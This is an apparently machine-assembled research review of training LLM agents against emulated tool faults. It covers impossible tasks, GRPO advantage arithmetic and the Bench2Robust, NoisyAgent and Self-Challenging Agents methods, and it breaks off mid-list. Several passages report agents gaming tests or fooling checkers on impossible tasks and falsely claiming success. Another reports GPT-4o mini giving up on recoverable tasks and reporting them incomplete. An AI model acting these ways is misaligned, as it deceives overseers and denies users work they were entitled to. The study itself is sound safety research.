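# Keeping Adversarially Generated Tool Faults Recoverable and Fair

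## Why an emulator rewarded for agent failure produces impossible tasks

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, book a flight or edit a file, and uses each result to choose its next call. Real tools sometimes fail because servers time out, permissions lapse or records go stale. An agent that has only used working tools may then loop, give up, or report a success that never happened, so developers have begun to train agents on tools that are made to fail. An easy way to get such tools is to have a second language model, the tool emulator, write outputs in place of the real software. The emulator can produce a fault, meaning an output that differs from what the working tool would have returned, as easily as a normal output.

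Developers can choose in advance which faults the agent meets, draw them at random, or reward the emulator each time the agent fails so that it finds the agent's weak spots. This reward makes the emulator an adversary, but it is highest for tasks that no agent could complete. Researchers had the same problem earlier with programs that generated mazes and web forms, and many of the remedies come from that work.

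### How an agent learns from tool tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the usual setup for tool tasks. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a tool call, which may change the environment, for instance by adding a row to a database. The tool's response is added to the text the agent reads before its next action. After the last step, a checker, which may be a short program, examines the final state and the agent's answer and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

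A common algorithm for turning these scores into learning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. As *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) writes it, an attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and the standard deviation computed over the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, a negative one makes them less likely. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1.

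All this takes many tool calls, and live services are slow, costly and unstable. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) replaced them with o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Its prompt contained the tool specifications, the expected output format, the interaction history and one sample run. The model generated tool outputs and error messages, then graded the attempt 1 or 0 at the end. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 64.7% of the two-application tasks in OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, compared with 60.8% after training in the real environment. On three-application tasks, the figures were 34.5% and 28.6%. Li and colleagues point to the error messages as one reason. The real environment returned the same terse failure notice each time, while the emulator's messages gave specific causes, such as a meeting that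 clashed with a lunch break. They also warn that the emulator may behave differently from deployed tools.

In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one 8-billion-parameter model simulate the tools, the user and the grader. They argue that the simulated outputs need not be true. If an emulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle, the agent still learns to pick the right tool, pass the right city and read the right field, whatever the actual weather. They do require the feedback to be reasonable and consistent, but an emulator rewarded for the agent's failures has an incentive to give unreasonable or inconsistent feedback.

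### Why let the emulator choose the faults

Tool faults for training can be generated without an adversary. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool returns across nine public benchmarks, found that 24,510 of them (about 14%) were errors, sorted these into eight families and injected them into training at a fixed probability. *ParaAgent* (2026) combines an emulator trained on real request-response pairs with a rule that inserts rate limits and network failures. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) takes its faults from a fixed taxonomy and trains the agent to imitate recoveries written by GPT-5. With one 12-billion-parameter model, the agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, compared with 32.76% for an agent trained only on successful runs, though GPT-5 also did the grading.

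The argument for adaptive faults is that a fixed list becomes less useful as agents improve. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, injected tool errors into tasks on an isolated GitLab server and tested whether written recovery advice helped. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models, Sol and Claude, already completed the recoverable cases without it. *SENTINEL* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed set of training tasks matches an agent's remaining weaknesses less and less as the agent improves. Changing the faults on a schedule only partly solves this problem. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), where a language model plays a search engine, a formula sets the probability of a noisy document from the number of training steps, so the probability changes at the same pace however well the agent performs.

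An emulator can also adapt within a run. Two agents given the same question soon issue different queries, so *DeepStress* (2026), a stress test for search agents, generates each flawed document when the agent sends the query. An emulator that learned which flaw to insert, and when, could test an agent in situations that no prepared list of errors would cover.

### Solvable, recoverable and fair

Solvability, recoverability and fairness are easy to confuse. A task is *solvable* if at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can still satisfy the checker with the task's faults active. A fault is *recoverable* if the task is still solvable from the point the agent has reached. A fault is *fair* if the checker does not score behaviour as failure when it is sensible given what the agent can observe.

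A task can be solvable and still contain positions from which the agent cannot recover. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge in a grid world. If an attacker scrambles the agent's observations or movements while it is on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. The task is still solvable if there is a detour, because a good policy avoids the bridge, but if the bridge is the only way across, no policy can succeed.

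Whether a fault is fair depends on what information the agent had, which can't be determined from the fault or the outcome. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-injection tests, observes that two runs can contain the same injected fault and end the same way even though a later tool call exposed the true record in one and nothing contradicted the error in the other. Fairness is most in doubt for what *Bench2Robust* (2026) classes as silent corruptions (partial data, stale values, factual errors), which lack an explicit signal such as a timeout. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) remarks that a truncated result gives the agent no error to reflect on, and the same is true of other silent failures.

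### Five faults in a refund task

The running example is an agent that works for an online shop. A customer asks for a refund on an order, and the agent must look up the order and record the refund. When the agent stops, a checker reads the database and returns 1 if the refund is there and 0 if it is not. The emulator can choose among five faults. The success rates in the table are invented, both for the current agent and for the best available policy. The adversary's payoff is one minus the agent's success rate.

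| Fault | Agent | Best policy | Adversary's payoff | Solvable? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lookup times out, but works on a retry | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 2. The lookup tool is blocked; another tool gives the same data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 3. Every route to the refund is blocked | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | no | no |
| 4. The lookup returns "no such order", yet the checker demands the refund | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes | no |
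| 5. A coin flip at the start decides whether the refund tool works at all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | on heads only | not on tails |

Fault 4 is unfair. The lookup gives a false reply, and nothing else the agent can read shows that the order exists, so a careful clerk would tell the customer that there is no such order and stop. The checker scores that as failure. The fault is still solvable, because the policy that reaches 0.8 ignores the lookup and records the refund anyway. It is even recoverable, since the agent can still issue the refund after reading the false reply. Fault 3 is unfair because the checker gives no credit for an honest report that the refund could not go through, although some benchmarks do.

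The adversary picks fault 3, which makes the task impossible and earns a reward of 1.0. If its designers screen only for solvability, it switches to the false "no such order", which leaves the task solvable but misleading and earns 0.9. The blocked lookup with a working substitute is probably the most useful of the five for training, but it earns only 0.8.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, describe this kind of objective for an adversary that builds websites. They write it as −R, where R is the return of the learning agent, and with scores of 0 and 1 it ranks faults exactly as "one minus success" does. An adversary with this objective, they note, has an incentive to create "excessively difficult or impossible environments". Nothing in the formula mentions what a better agent could have done. (Paying for the gap to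 a better agent, known as regret, is the classic repair.)

Training strengthens the emulator's preference for total blockage. As the agent learns to retry, the emulator's reward for a timeout falls from 0.4 towards 0. As the agent learns to switch tools, the reward for a blocked lookup falls from 0.8 towards 0.1. The reward for total blockage stays at 1.0 because nothing the agent can learn would lower it.

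### What the agent loses

When all eight attempts at the blocked refund score 0, their mean and standard deviation are also 0. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) shows that each advantage is then (0 − 0)/(0 + ε) = 0, where ε is the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The eight runs therefore contribute nothing to the reward-based part of the update.

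All the attempts in a group can also get the same score by chance on a solvable task. For a success rate p and a group of G attempts, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this is about 2% for the timeout, 17% for the blocked lookup, 43% for the false "no such order" and 100% for total blockage. For the coin flip it is under 1%, if each attempt gets its own flip. That low figure makes the coin flip look more useful for training than it is, because the scores differ only by luck and the resulting updates are random and average out to zero.

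When every attempt in a group scores zero, the task could be either hard or impossible. *Learning from All-Failed Groups* models a task as a chain of H steps in which the agent takes the right action with probability ε each time. One attempt succeeds with probability ε^H, and a group of K attempts contains at least one success with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε^H)^K. On average, it takes 1/q groups to get the first one with a success. With ten steps, a 50% chance of the right action at each, and eight attempts per group, that is about 128 groups. For an impossible task q is zero, but 50 groups without a success would hardly distinguish it from this hard one. The same problem arises with real agents. In *Knowledge in the Harness*, agents failed all four trial runs on 112 training tasks, but 70 of those tasks then produced a group with mixed scores in the first epoch of training. Discarding every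 task with only failed trials would have removed those 70 as well.

Barren groups also shrink the gradient from useful ones. The loss is averaged over all attempts in a batch, including those with zero advantage, so if they make up half the batch, the gradient is half as large. *Selective Rollout* (2026) tested stopping unpromising groups early on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. This cut the zero-advantage share of the batch from about 40% to about 28% and increased the size of the gradient by a factor of 1.16. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems on which every attempt fails correlates strongly with lower relative performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This correlation is only limited evidence that barren groups harm training, because a model that is worse for any other reason will also fail whole groups more often.

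Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on TravelPlanner, where the agent plans trips with six search tools, and randomly replaced tool outputs with a message that the tool was not available. They then tested the agent with all tools working. Failure rates of up to 5% per call hardly changed the result. At 10%, training became slower and erratic, and test success fell clearly, which they attributed to a shortage of successful runs to learn from. The demonstration runs in the same project averaged 9.2 tool calls, a length at which a 10% failure rate affects about 62% of runs and a 5% rate about 38%. These faults were random, and a second call would usually have worked. An adversary that places faults where they do the most damage should cause the same shortage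 at a lower failure rate, though nobody seems to have measured that.

Wu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the trips. An agent trained only on hard requests succeeded on 25.9% of test tasks, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on easy requests and 49.9% for one trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests. Their pipeline had checked that the trips were feasible before it wrote the requests, so solvability alone does not make a task worth training on. An adversary confined to solvable faults could still leave a weak agent with too few successes to learn from.

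One existing remedy listed in *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) is to filter out groups in which all scores are the same. This preserves the size of the gradient, but unless the designers also withhold the adversary's reward for discarded groups, the adversary still receives 1.0 for each blocked refund, and the filter discards a growing share of the computation.

Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) extracted from three open models an internal direction that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, activation along this direction rose over the turns before a model gamed its tests. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced cheating in one of the three, a Qwen model. In GPT-OSS, however, the activation did not separate cheating runs from honest failures. Cheating is still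 a concern for the refund agent under GRPO. If the agent fools the checker when every proper route is blocked, that attempt is the only one in its group with a score above zero, so the update reinforces it.

Faults like the false "no such order" cause harm through the same arithmetic, even when the agent has no loophole to exploit. Suppose one of eight attempts ignores the lookup and records the refund, while the other seven report that the order does not exist. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the attempt that ignored the evidence gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven careful ones gets −0.38. Repeated over many updates, this teaches the agent to ignore the lookup's result or skip the lookup. The training curve would look healthy, with success climbing from 0.1 towards 0.8, and the harm would appear only later, when the lookup works and the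 order really does not exist.

### The nearest published systems

Literature searches found no published system that trains a tool emulator by reinforcement learning to cause ordinary faults and reports how many of the resulting tasks are unsolvable. The parts of such a system exist separately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict what environments return, but rewards it for fidelity. *SafeAgent* (2025) has both a standard tool simulator and an adversarial one, which is prompted rather than trained against the agent to produce risky results, such as an email with a phishing link. Other projects train or optimise a generator against an agent, but the generator writes something other than tool faults: whole tasks in *Tool-R0* (2026) and *GenEnv* (2025), complete environments in code in *SPADE* (2026), and the behaviour of a difficult user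 in StressSim, the system from *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026).

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) comes closest. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that plants malicious instructions for a browsing agent in a simulated web. The adversary is rewarded for a "success flip", a run that succeeds on the clean page but fails when replayed with the injection, and earns nothing for failures that would have happened anyway. This works for malicious instructions because an agent can generally ignore them and finish the job. It would not work for ordinary tool faults. If the refund agent succeeds nine times in ten with working tools, blocking every route flips all nine successes. No other fault can flip more, so total blockage is still the adversary's best choice.

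The closest available figures come from grid worlds, because none are available for tool emulators. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generated random pairs of a goal and a level in batches of 4,096 and checked by program whether the agent could reach the objects that the goal required. Only 3–4% of the pairs were solvable when the generator drew goal and level independently, compared with about 85% when it chose the goal to suit the level. Neither method involved an adversary. For tool tasks, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) deliberately made problems infeasible by removing the tools they depended on, and human reviewers confirmed over 94% of a sample of 283. The first check relies on the level's map and the second on a fixed list of tools. An emulator that invents its outputs as it goes provides neither, and whether a refund was still possible after a fault can depend on replies that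 the emulator has not yet written.

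## Bench2Robust: deciding in advance whether recovery is possible

*Bench2Robust*, a framework from researchers at Amazon, determines before the agent's first tool call whether recovery will be possible. It keeps an existing benchmark's working tools and adds a layer of code between them and the agent. For each episode (one attempt at a task), this layer selects which tools will stay unavailable to the end. That selection determines whether the agent can recover by retrying, only by switching tools, or not at all.

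### Three scenarios and a registry of tools

In scenario S1, every tool the task needs remains usable, so the agent can complete the task by retrying. In S2, the code blocks one tool for the whole episode, but another tool gives the same information, so the agent has to switch. In S3, the code blocks every way to complete the task, and the agent should stop and hand the case to a human, which the researchers call escalation.

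To set up S2 and S3, the code uses a registry for each domain that lists which tools can replace one another and which paths complete the task. The retail tasks come from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench and an extension of it. The researchers added five tools to the standard 16, each giving the agent another way to get data it could already access. For example, an agent that cannot fetch one order can list all of the customer's orders, and an agent that cannot look up a product by its number can search by name. For S2, the code picks a pair of interchangeable tools that matter to the task and blocks one at random. For S3, it blocks all the viable paths in the registry.

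Whether an S2 episode is actually solvable depends on how accurate the registry is. The list of a customer's orders is only a summary and may lack a field the task needs. In one run the researchers describe, the agent replaced a failed order lookup with three calls to other tools. They don't report replaying a known solution with the tool blocked, which would have confirmed that the episodes are solvable. The five added tools only look things up, so they can't replace a shop's only refund tool, and blocking that tool creates an S3 episode.

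### What happens at each tool call

Calls to a blocked tool always fail. For every other call, the code picks one of three outcomes at random: the tool works normally (probability 0.60), the agent gets an explicit error (0.26), or the agent gets a reply that looks normal but is wrong (0.14). The code allows at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. Blocked calls do not count towards these limits.

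The limits ensure that the third consecutive call to an unblocked tool always returns the true result. Without them, bad luck could make an S1 episode as unrecoverable as an S3 one. At a 40% fault rate, twelve calls would produce 4.8 faults on average, and some episodes would have many more.

The six explicit faults are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, malformed responses, refused credentials and changed field names. In these cases the tool does not run and the database does not change, so an agent that retries a timed-out refund cannot issue it twice. In a real timeout, the request may go through before the connection drops, which the researchers acknowledge they do not simulate.

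With the three silent faults, the tool runs normally and the code then alters the text the agent reads. It may empty an important field, turn "delivered" back into "pending", or change a number by 10–25%. If the tool issued a refund, that refund is in the database even if the reply suggests otherwise, and an agent that tries again could record a second one. Repeating a lookup is harmless but may produce a different wrong value.

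The training reward penalises the retrying that S1 is supposed to teach. A completed task earns up to 1, but the reward is halved if the agent makes the same call three times and drops to zero at four. At the default fault rate, an order lookup has a 16% chance of failing twice. The third call is then certain to work, but making it halves the agent's reward.

### Why random persistence confuses luck with skill

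Many fault-injection tests leave it to chance whether a failed tool starts working again. An agent that repeats every failed call without reading the error then looks robust whenever the tool happens to start working, while an agent that makes a sensible attempt to recover may score zero because the failure persists. The success rate therefore reflects both the quality of the agent's decisions and chance.

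Luck also determines which behaviour training reinforces. If the agent always retries a failed lookup and the lookup recovers half the time, GRPO reinforces the lucky retries and discourages the unlucky ones, so the agent doesn't learn when to retry. If the designers choose the scenario in advance, they can see that always retrying works in S1 and fails in S2.

Some luck remains because the code still picks faults at random within S1 and S2. Grouping the attempts for training adds more luck. For each task, the agent makes eight attempts with working tools and eight with faults, and the algorithm computes one mean and one standard deviation for all sixteen. An attempt can therefore get a negative advantage just because it had faults and eight of the others did not.

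### What agents lose and what helps them recover

The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, without the added substitute tools. In 69 of the 70 combinations, the models did worse with faults than without them. The largest drop was 46.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general retail requests, where success fell from 71.9% to 25.2%. The exception, a 6-point gain on a set of 50 airline tasks, is within the noise, as are several of the smaller drops. High scores with working tools gave little protection against faults; GLM-4.7, for example, completed 89.5% of telecom tasks with working tools but 68.4% with faults.

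The evaluation focused on solvable episodes, so deliberately impossible tasks don't explain these losses. The fault rate explains part of them. The researchers call the 40% rate an intentionally severe stress test, and when they cut it to 5% of calls, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 402 retail tasks rose from 21.6% to 53.2%.

Bench2Robust tests two remedies. The first, Bayesian Tool Memory, is a block of text in the agent's prompt. For each tool and type of error, it gives an estimate, based on earlier runs, of how often an episode still succeeds after that error. It also lists each tool's substitute and gives rules, such as retrying at least once and handing over to a human only after trying the alternatives. The second remedy is reinforcement learning on the three scenarios using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the memory in the prompt during training.

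The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model on the 402 retail tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training.

| | Working tools | Faults, standard tools | Faults, substitutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, the memory alone adds 16.8 points, training alone adds 6.3, and the two together add 20.7. Once the agent has the memory, training adds another 3.9 points with the standard tools and 1.9 with the substitutes. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller gains, rising from 33.3% to 41.4% with both remedies. The researchers trained each model only once, so the variation between training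 runs is unknown.

Most of the memory's benefit seems to come from the substitutes and rules. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, they added 10.5 points when the researchers kept the memory fixed, compared with 1.7 for the estimated recovery rates alone. The memory in the table also updates after each test episode, based on whether the benchmark scored the agent as successful. A deployed agent would rarely get such a reliable signal.

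The memory helped most when the tool reported an error. In episodes with server errors, it raised success from 6.2% to 31.2%. In episodes with factual errors, success fell from 33.8% to 29.2%, although the trained agent with the memory reached 39.8%. Advice about which tool to try next probably does little to help an agent that has not noticed anything wrong.

### How an adversary could work within a scenario

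Only some of the five refund faults fit this scheme neatly. The timeout belongs in S1, the blocked lookup with a working substitute in S2, and total blockage in S3. The coin flip is no longer a separate case, because the designers decide in advance whether the refund tool will work and label the episode S1 or S3 accordingly.

The false "no such order" also counts as S1, with a silent fault added. Because of the limit on consecutive faults, a third lookup would show the order, and the list of the customer's orders might show it sooner. The agent can therefore find evidence against the false reply, which it could not do in the original example. But it still has no reason to look again, and the S1 label means only that the task is solvable, not that the fault is fair.

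*Bench2Robust* draws its faults at random, but an adversary could choose them within the same structure. This is an inference from the design, and the researchers did not test it. The designers would choose the scenario. In S2, the adversary would choose which tool of a registered pair to block, and in both S1 and S2 it would choose which other calls to spoil and how. Separate code would enforce the limits of five faults and two in a row. The adversary's reward would be one minus the agent's success rate in S1 and S2, and zero in S3.

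The adversary could then no longer earn the reward through total blockage. It would earn the most by blocking the tools whose substitutes the agent knows least well, and it would earn less as the agent learned to use those substitutes. The adversary could not be allowed to influence the choice of scenario, because it would avoid S3, where it earns nothing, and the agent would get no practice at stopping.

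An adversary could still mislead the agent with silent faults. Random corruption rarely produces the same wrong value twice, but an adversary could return "no such order" on two consecutive lookups. An agent that repeated the lookup three times and believed the majority would then be wrong. The designers could limit the adversary to explicit errors, but then the agent would get no practice with silent ones.

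The limits also depend on having a real tool behind the faults. In *Bench2Robust*, the third lookup returns the true order because a working database holds it. If a language model emulated the whole shop, it would need a separate record of the true state that the adversary could not change.

### Should the agent earn credit for stopping?

An agent that only trains on solvable tasks never needs to learn when to give up. S3 episodes could teach it to stop and report the problem instead of looping or falsely claiming that it issued a refund. But the benchmark's checker only passes completed tasks, so an agent that correctly stops in S3 still fails. The researchers could have added a reward for stopping, but they feared that the agent would learn to quit on solvable tasks as well.

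Bench2Robust introduced S3 late in training, first in 10% of episodes and then in 25%. The agent escalated in 23.7% of runs before this change and 33.3% after it, which is weak evidence that it learned when to stop. Before S3, no episode was impossible, so blocked paths cannot justify those earlier escalations. The paper uses these numbers only to monitor training and does not claim that the agent learned correct stopping from the reward.

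The reward also gives partial credit for an unfinished task: up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent completed, multiplied by the repetition penalty. An agent that has completed half of them gets 0.15 if it stops, 0.075 if it has made the same call three times, and 0 if it has made it four times. Stopping therefore earns slightly more than looping. However, the algorithm compares these attempts with eight others in which the agent had working tools for the same task. If all eight earn 1 and the blocked attempts earn close to 0, every blocked attempt gets an advantage of about −1, including those in which the agent stopped correctly.

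A simple calculation shows what a reward for stopping would change. In the final phase of training, 45% of episodes are S2 and 25% are S3. If an agent is equally likely to reach a blocked tool in either scenario, the chance that a substitute exists when it reaches one is about 64%. Suppose the agent completes 32% of S2 episodes when it continues, roughly the original model's success rate with substitutes. The table gives its average reward for three habits, leaving out partial credit and penalties.

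| Agent's habit | No credit for stopping | Credit of 0.3 in S3 | Credit of 1 in S3 | Credit of 1 in S3, only after trying every registered path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first blocked tool | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Continues and never stops | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tries the substitutes, then stops | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without credit, the second and third habits earn the same, so the agent has no reason to learn to stop. With full credit, the third habit is best, but an agent that has not yet learned it does better by quitting immediately than by continuing, which supports the researchers' concern. A smaller credit would make continuing the better choice for that agent.

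Using the last column is another possible solution, since the registry already lists the paths the agent should try. But the agent might learn to call every tool once by rote, and someone would have to check that its final report was honest. The researchers tested neither kind of credit.

Gupta's experiments show early quitting in practice, though after advice rather than after a reward. The advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." In 20 matched pairs of runs with GPT-4o mini, the agent completed the task after a neutral reminder but failed after the advice. All 20 involved rate limits that would have expired within five seconds. In the failed runs, the agent called none of the six tools still available and reported the task incomplete. The message also contained retry times and several prohibitions, so it isn't certain that the quoted sentence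 caused the behaviour.

### When a tool disappears

Gupta also included a condition in which the agent loses permission to write after making one change and can no longer finish. In an earlier comparison of four recovery policies, none of the three models completed the task under this condition, and Gupta notes that stopping and reporting the refusal may be the right response. In another condition, the server rejected the first three attempts to write but would have accepted a fourth. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini completed none of those runs. Readers can't tell from a success rate of zero whether the agent gave up too soon or had no way to succeed, unless the designers recorded which case applied.

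Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separated noticing a fault from recovering from it. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks with one fault per run. When the test code removed a tool and reported it as unavailable, the agents treated this as a problem in 91.2% of runs but reached the expected final state in only 39.9%. The right baseline for recovery is 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state. Recovery after a timeout was 59.6%, too close to that baseline to show an effect.

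When a tool was missing, the agents made three or more consecutive calls to the same tool in 12.5% of runs, compared with 21.4% after timeouts. They also took about one and a half more steps than in fault-free runs, which suggests that they looked for another way to complete the task and often did not find one.

It's unclear how many of them could have found one. Kraishan writes that tools work normally after the fault, so recovery is possible, but also describes a missing tool as the one fault that no retry can undo. The results do not separate tasks with a substitute from tasks without one, and an agent that correctly stopped would count as failing to recover. The 39.9% could reflect poor planning, impossible tasks, or both. The S2 and S3 labels are meant to make this distinction.

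Silent faults gave the opposite result. The agents noticed a wrong value in 58.8% of runs, but their recovery rate was 60.4%, again close to the fault-free figure. Kraishan cautions that this measure covers only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong delivery date and passes it on to the customer, the database is still correct and the run counts as a recovery.

### Raising the noise as the agent copes

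Two projects connected with the Chinese company Meituan adjust the faults to the agent's progress instead of labelling episodes. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes one of them, used to train a model with 560 billion parameters. During training, the team added unclear user instructions, tool failures, inconsistent replies and partial results. It compared the model's success on the same tasks with and without this noise, and made the noise harder as the gap narrowed. On a noisy version of VitaBench, a benchmark of tasks such as food delivery and travel booking, the model scored 20.5, while one trained without noise scored 13.3. On the normal version, their scores were almost the same, at 29.3 and 28.6.

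The report states that the noise does not make tasks unsolvable, but its account of noise training does not describe a test of this. The team did check the tasks before adding noise. It built each task around a sequence of tool calls that could run, and added more tools only when the data they depended on was already in place, because an inconsistent database could make a correct solution fail. These checks show that a task can be solved when its tools work, but not that it can still be solved when some of them fail.

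*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains a very similar method, NoisyAgent, in more detail. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, alters the user's behaviour and some of the tool outputs, so it partly acts as a tool emulator. It gets no reward when the agent fails. Training starts without noise. When the agent's success rate with noise is less than 5 percentage points below its rate with working tools, the researchers make the noise harder and add it to more of the attempts, up to half.

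They too state that tasks remain solvable. For user noise, they change only how the user behaves, for example by making a request vague. The goal stays the same, so it still matches the checker, but the agent may be unable to get the details it needs. For tool noise, they say only that the interaction can continue. They set no limit on repeated failures of one tool and describe no check on misleading replies, such as a validity judge (a second model that assesses whether the altered task still makes sense).

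The 5-point rule indirectly limits impossible tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of attempts with working tools and noise never helps it. If noise makes one attempt in eight impossible, success falls by at least 5 points and the researchers do not add more noise. The rule gives less protection when the agent is weaker. At a 20% success rate, a quarter of the noisy attempts could be impossible before the gap reached 5 points. The researchers also use the rule only to decide when to increase the noise, not when to reduce it.

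Impossible tasks do less damage in Chen and colleagues' method than in *Bench2Robust*, because the method compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts. If eight attempts with working tools all succeed and eight noisy ones all fail, every advantage is zero. The agent learns nothing from the impossible task, but it also isn't discouraged from stopping correctly.

Mixing noisy and normal attempts mattered more than the schedule for noise difficulty. On noisy delivery tasks, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 21.5% after training with the full method and 20.0% when the noise stayed at a fixed difficulty. When every training attempt had noise, it scored 13.25%, less than the 16.0% it reached after training without noise.

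## Self-Challenging Agents: requiring a working solution with every challenge

*Bench2Robust* depends on a registry to show which tasks an agent can still complete. Another way to keep out impossible tasks is to require a working solution with each one. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, does this for whole tasks rather than for faults. A challenger explores the tools and writes a task, and an executor tries to solve it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, plays both roles when the system trains without help from a stronger model.

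### What the challenger must supply

In the retail environment, the challenger starts with a shop's database and about 15 tools. It looks up a customer and their orders, then writes four things:

- an instruction, such as a request to return a skateboard and refund a PayPal account
- a checker
- an example solution
- three failure cases, which are near misses such as returning the wrong item

Every part of the task except the instruction is code. A program resets the database and accepts the task only if all the code runs, the example solution passes the checker, and none of the failure cases pass. Otherwise, the challenger gets the error message and can revise the task.

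The example solution guards against impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, and the failure cases against lenient checkers. In one task without failure cases, a customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the checker only tested whether the order's status had changed to "item modified", so exchanging the wrong item would have passed.

The challenger is a fixed, prompted model that earns no reward and isn't trained on how the executor performs. The paper mentions an older method, asymmetric self-play, in which one agent acts first and a second tries to reach the same end state. The first agent's reward encourages it to do things that are hard to imitate, but its own run proves that the end state is reachable. Self-Challenging Agents keeps this kind of proof without the adversarial reward, so its results don't show how well the tests would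 work with a challenger that is rewarded when the executor fails.

### What the experiments found

To see what each component contributes, one of the researchers read 50 attempts at retail tasks for each version of the challenger's output.

| What the challenger supplies | Proposals that pass the tests | Main problem in accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and checker | 47.7% | The task is impossible |
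| The same, plus an example solution | 9.5% | The checker is too lenient |
| The same, plus failure cases | 5.2% | The instruction lacks necessary information |

Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the share of tasks with lenient checkers. These checkers were rare among the original proposals, but they accept almost any solution, so tasks that used them were more likely to survive. Some checkers reported a pass even when the agent did nothing. Adding failure cases eliminated such false passes from the sample.

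The remaining problem resembles the false "no such order" in the refund example. One accepted instruction asks the agent to return a smart thermostat "from the order", and the checker inspects order #W7895761. The instruction identifies neither the customer nor the order. The researchers' procedure may have contributed, because it deletes order numbers from retail instructions so that the agent must find the customer's account first. A solution that contains the order number still works, although the agent may have no way to learn it. An adversarial challenger would have a strong incentive to write more such tasks, since they pass all the tests and the agent usually fails.

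Training on the accepted tasks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average success from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments. An earlier method, in which the model wrote only instructions and judged success itself, reached 12.9%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In retail it rose from 8.9% to 13.0%, and in airline bookings from 2.5% to 4.2%. The published web-browsing prompt requires only an instruction and an expected answer, so example solutions probably contributed little to the largest gain. The earlier method also wrote its tasks without exploring the tools, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Training an agent on each version in the table would have isolated the effect of requiring a solution, but the researchers did not do this.

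In this experiment, the executor trained only on its successful attempts. An impossible task therefore wasted computation but added no bad training examples, while a lenient checker passed bad attempts that the executor then trained on. With this training method, the failure cases probably protected the agent more than the example solutions did.

The tests greatly increase the compute needed to generate tasks. At a 5.2% pass rate, 800 accepted tasks require about 15,400 proposals. Generating the retail tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 24 hours for the executor's attempts. A smaller set might not have been enough. In the calculation environment, training on 200 tasks slightly reduced test success, while training on 800 gave steady gains.

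When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks, the tests also narrowed the range of difficulty, measured by the length of the example solution. They had much less effect on tasks from a 70-billion-parameter model. Requiring a working solution limits the challenger to tasks it can solve itself.

### Replaying a solution with a fault active

The same idea could be used to screen tool faults. This is an inference from the design, since the researchers generated tasks and not faults. The designers would start with a task whose recorded solution passes when the tools work, and then test each fault the adversary proposes:

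1. Reset the database, activate the fault and run the recorded solution. If the checker passes it, accept the fault.
2. If the solution breaks, ask for a second sequence of actions that recovers, and run it from a fresh start with the same fault.
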